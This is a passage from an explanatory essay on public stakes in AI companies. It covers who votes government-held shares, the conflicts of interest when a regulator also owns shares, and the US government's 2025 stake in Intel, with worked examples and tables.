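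These results fit the worry in American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* that government directors would pursue political aims and that companies would start competing for official favour. They give reason for concern about the Sanders fund, which would own half of each company and appoint directors. They apply less to a fund that holds 1% or 2% of many companies, as Norway's does, or one whose shares carry no votes. The funds in the study also paid for their shares, so the results don't measure how investors respond when a government takes shares without paying.

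The US government has recently acquired stakes in as many as thirty companies, according to Cameron. Most of these stakes are too new to show whether the companies invest more or less as a result.

### When slower progress is an aim

Some people would welcome less investment in AI. Sanders has said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". If a levy reduced the number of companies in a race from 16 to eight, the leading company might also be able to take the kind of pause for safety tests that Bostrom has in mind.

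But a levy is a crude way to slow down dangerous research. It would stop Ines from building a model that designs new materials, while the largest companies would keep using the many data centres they have already paid for. Companies in countries without a levy could also catch up. The fund was partly meant to encourage caution, but a yearly payment from AI shares would give citizens a reason to oppose it. A law requiring developers to pass safety tests before training or releasing more powerful models would slow the risky work directly and still let Ines build her model.

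## Who votes the public's shares

A state can have a claim on a company's profit without a say in its decisions, or the reverse. The non-voting shares in Dean Baker's tax plan would give the state income but no control. When the US government let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel in 2025, it took what Fortune (2025) calls a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the government veto some of US Steel's decisions.

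### Four ways to vote on a harmful product

Dunmore, the bookkeeping company, could make another $100,000 a year by selling its clients' accounts to a lender. The lender would use them to charge struggling shops $150,000 a year more. Ruth, who has 60 shares, wants the deal, and Karim, who has 40, opposes it. A state with 2,000 citizens owns another 25 shares and would get a fifth of the extra profit, or $10 per citizen. The two sides would settle it by voting for rival directors.

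| Who casts the state's 25 votes | Total for the sale | Total against |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the shares carry no votes | 60 | 40 |
| An independent commission that objects | 60 | 65 |
| Citizens, 80% of whom object, each directing an equal part | 65 | 60 |
| The same citizens, if the majority directs all 25 votes | 60 | 65 |
| A minister who wants the sale | 85 | 40 |

If the shares carry no votes, Ruth decides whether the sale goes ahead, and the state can stop it only by passing a law against it. Founders and investors would object least to this arrangement, and it keeps politicians out of ordinary business decisions.

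An independent commission would cast the deciding vote between Ruth and Karim, and its instructions would matter as much as its members. If the law told it to earn the best return, it should vote for the sale, because the shops' losses don't appear in the fund's accounts. Senator Sanders's commission would have a broader task. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, it would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". Its seven commissioners would have to judge which decisions do that, and they would have no duty to object if an American AI company sold a harmful product only in Indonesia.

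Citizens could also direct the votes themselves, but the result would depend a lot on how the state counts them. If each citizen directs an equal part of the 25 votes, more than 90% have to object to stop Ruth. If the majority directs all 25, just over half is enough, but a small organised group could decide for everyone when few people vote. Bostrom suggests that charities and other institutions that hold shares for poor people could decide how to vote through internal democratic processes, which might give even Budi, who has no savings, a small say. In a country of 340 million people with stakes in dozens of companies, citizens would more realistically elect trustees or choose from a few ready-made voting policies.

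Under direct government control, a minister decides how to vote the shares and may have other aims. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) report in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the Trump administration forced US Steel to reopen a plant in Illinois within months of gaining partial control of the company. They count this as a success because the plant employs union members. But a minister with that power could also let Dunmore sell the accounts in return for a new office in the minister's home town.

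### When the regulator owns shares

The state would still have an interest in profit if it had no votes. Suppose a safety test delays a new model and costs AI companies $10 billion in profit. The US government taxes company profits at 21%, so it loses $2.1 billion even if it owns no shares. If it also owned half of the companies, it would lose half of the remaining $7.9 billion, which would bring its total loss to about $6 billion, almost three times as much.

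One reply is that states already depend on company taxes. This is partly right for safety rules, where owning shares only strengthens an incentive that the tax already creates. But shares can also give the government a new incentive to shield AI companies from competitors. Suppose a ban on cheap foreign models lets American AI companies earn another $20 billion and makes the American businesses that use AI pay $30 billion more. The government collects $4.2 billion more tax from the AI companies but $6.3 billion less from their customers, so it loses money on the ban if it owns no shares but gains if it owns half of the AI companies.

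| Change in the government's income | Taxes only | Taxes and 10% of the shares | Taxes and half of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety test costs AI companies $10 billion | −$2.10 billion | −$2.89 billion | −$6.05 billion |
| A ban on cheap foreign models | −$2.10 billion | −$0.52 billion | +$5.80 billion |

With these numbers, the state gains from the ban once it owns more than about 13% of the AI companies. A fund that also owned the companies that use AI, as OpenAI proposed, would gain much less from a ban.

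A government that owns shares in a company is also more tempted to rescue it. When a company fails, its creditors are paid first and its shareholders usually lose everything. A government that owned half of an AI company could protect its stake by lending the company money. Governments also rescue companies they don't own. According to Fortune (2025), the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the Great Recession for a stake of roughly 60%, and lost about $10 billion when it sold the shares.

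Critics of public stakes have mostly focused on this conflict of interest. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, warns that a government with a stake in an AI company "may think twice before intervening aggressively". Brad Stone, the editor of Bloomberg Businessweek, suspects this is one reason AI executives are so willing to offer their stock.

The problem is worst in the country where the companies are based, because its government also regulates them. Norway's fund profits from Nvidia, but Norway doesn't write Nvidia's safety rules or decide where the company may sell its chips.

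### The case for using the votes

Wilkins and Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, believe that public shares should carry votes and board seats. Money is a fairly small part of their argument. They expect the shares in the Sanders plan to pay dividends of only tens of billions of dollars a year, far less than the $350 billion Sanders has in mind. They mainly want the public to have a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. Voters can't elect OpenAI's board, for example, or decide whether a model should favour accuracy over keeping people hooked.

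They argue that a public director could overturn a policy of producing misleading AI content for quick profit, or vote to run data centres on renewable energy instead of gas. This overstates a single director's power. Intel's board has 11 members, so a public director there would need five allies to win a vote. The Sanders fund would have a much better chance, because it would own half the votes in each company.

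The evidence from abroad is suggestive but modest. Norway's fund votes to limit executives' pay, and the government has told it to press companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Many other large investors make similar demands. It is harder to find a state that used its shares to give up a large profit from a harmful product.

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier would rather regulate AI the way governments regulate airlines and drug companies. A law would also cover companies in which the public owns no shares. But laws take time to write, while a director who hears of a new danger at a board meeting can object that day. Wilkins and Tucker also concede that a government could misuse its votes. It might be too timid to oppose the managers, or corrupt enough to use the boards to enrich the president's family.

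### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel, about 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. It paid with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. Intel called the stake passive, with no board seat and no special right to information.

One part of the deal gives the government influence without votes. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which the government can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years. At the share price of early November 2026, the warrants would have been worth $8.7 billion, which Intel would have to hand over in cash or shares if it sold control of its factories.

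The government's shares in Intel carry votes, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said they would not. The government has to vote the way Intel's board recommends, except on matters that would break the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations under it, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

A government's promise to vote with the board makes it harder for other shareholders to outvote the board. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that shareholders cast about 3.2 billion votes on each contested proposal at the annual meeting in May. To win half of those votes against the board, other shareholders would have needed between 55% and 58% of the votes the government didn't hold. The exact figure depends on how many of the government's shares could vote, since some remain in escrow until Intel receives the last of the grants. If the government's shares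 had carried no votes, the threshold would have been 50%.

One of those proposals asked Intel to report on its exposure to China. The board opposed it, so the agreement committed the government to vote against it unless an exception applied. The proposal received only about 3% of the votes and would have failed even with the government's support. But the Commerce Department, which holds the shares, also administers the controls on selling advanced chips to China, so one might have expected it to want the report. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) reports that other departments wanted to blacklist a company suspected of helping China get such chips, but Commerce had the final say.

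Intel's directors had little freedom to refuse the deal, according to court documents described in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026). President Trump had called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. A Commerce Department lawyer then warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said he couldn't predict the consequences of refusing. The board's minutes call the terms unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. A shareholder has sued, alleging extortion. Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and got the grants released immediately. The court will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

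The government has since been an active owner. Tan travels to Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials, and Intel's finance chief briefs the department every quarter, according to *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*, 龙's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The department therefore regularly receives information that the agreement gives it no right to.

Officials have also helped Intel find customers. MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026) reports that Trump and Lutnick urged Apple's chief executive to use Intel's factories while he was asking them for relief from a tariff on chips. Nvidia and SpaceX reportedly came under similar pressure before signing deals with Intel. The talks with Apple seem to have begun before the government owned any shares, so the government's wish for an American chipmaker probably mattered more than the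 stake. But each new customer now also makes the government's shares more valuable, and Intel's share price reached a record after Trump announced the Apple deal. Competing chipmakers therefore have reason to doubt that Commerce will treat them fairly.

*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the government's shares, including those in escrow, at about $61 billion on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November. The November value is still 2.75 times what the government paid, and amounts to about $72 for each American. Nobody has received any of that money, because Intel suspended its dividend in 2024. The government has been free to sell most of the shares since late August, but only through large public offerings.

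The government's stake in Intel has been a good investment so far, but it is poor evidence that giving up votes keeps a government out of a company's business. The Commerce Department didn't need votes to influence Intel, because it controlled grants and the president had power over tariffs.

### Who votes for ordinary savers

Private investors' votes can be concentrated too. An index fund's managers usually vote the shares it holds. A few firms manage most of these funds, so they vote on behalf of millions of people who may not know which companies they own.

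In March 2026 the US government was Intel's largest shareholder with 8.4%, just ahead of the fund manager Vanguard with 8.1% (Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026)). Figures from Boardroom Alpha suggest that Vanguard, BlackRock, State Street and Geode together hold about 19% of Intel. Because many small shareholders don't vote, that 19% stake could amount to around 30% of the votes cast on a contested proposal. These figures are only for Intel, and fund managers have far less say at companies where founders hold shares with extra votes.

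Spreading ownership through index funds would therefore do little to spread control. Trump Accounts could make 70 million children part-owners of American companies, but fund managers would normally vote their shares. The same would be true of universal basic capital if people held it in such funds. Vanguard and BlackRock have begun to let some of their investors choose a voting policy, and a public fund could do the same. Most people would probably never choose one, so the default policy would matter most.

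### Rules for a public shareholder

The simplest safeguard is to limit the size of the stake, as with the 10% limit on Norway's fund. In the example of the ban on foreign models, a state with a 10% stake would still lose money. The limit would have to cover all public funds together, because several small funds could otherwise vote as one large owner. It would also rule out the control that Sanders and his supporters want.

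The Hoover Institution stresses independent managers more than any other safeguard. Its model is the board that invests more than C$700 billion for Canada's public pension plan. An independent process selects the directors for their expertise, and they, not politicians, appoint the managers and set the investment policy. The federal government can't change the rules without broad agreement from the provinces, which makes the board harder to capture than a commission that Congress could redesign with an ordinary law. But public owners still have to decide how to vote, and Norwegian politicians still argue about how their fund should vote and which companies it should exclude.

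For Intel, a first step would be to move the government's shares from the Commerce Department to a body with no power over export controls or grants. The officials who regulate Intel would then no longer manage the government's shares in it, although the president could still put pressure on both the department and the new body.

Wilkins and Tucker want Congress to oversee how the government votes its shares, as it oversees regulation. Legislators and citizens could do this more easily if a public fund published each vote, and the reasons for it, before the shareholder meeting. At Intel, however, the voting record would probably show the government almost always voting with the board. It would leave out the monthly meetings and the talks with Apple, so officials would also have to publish their contacts with the company and its customers.
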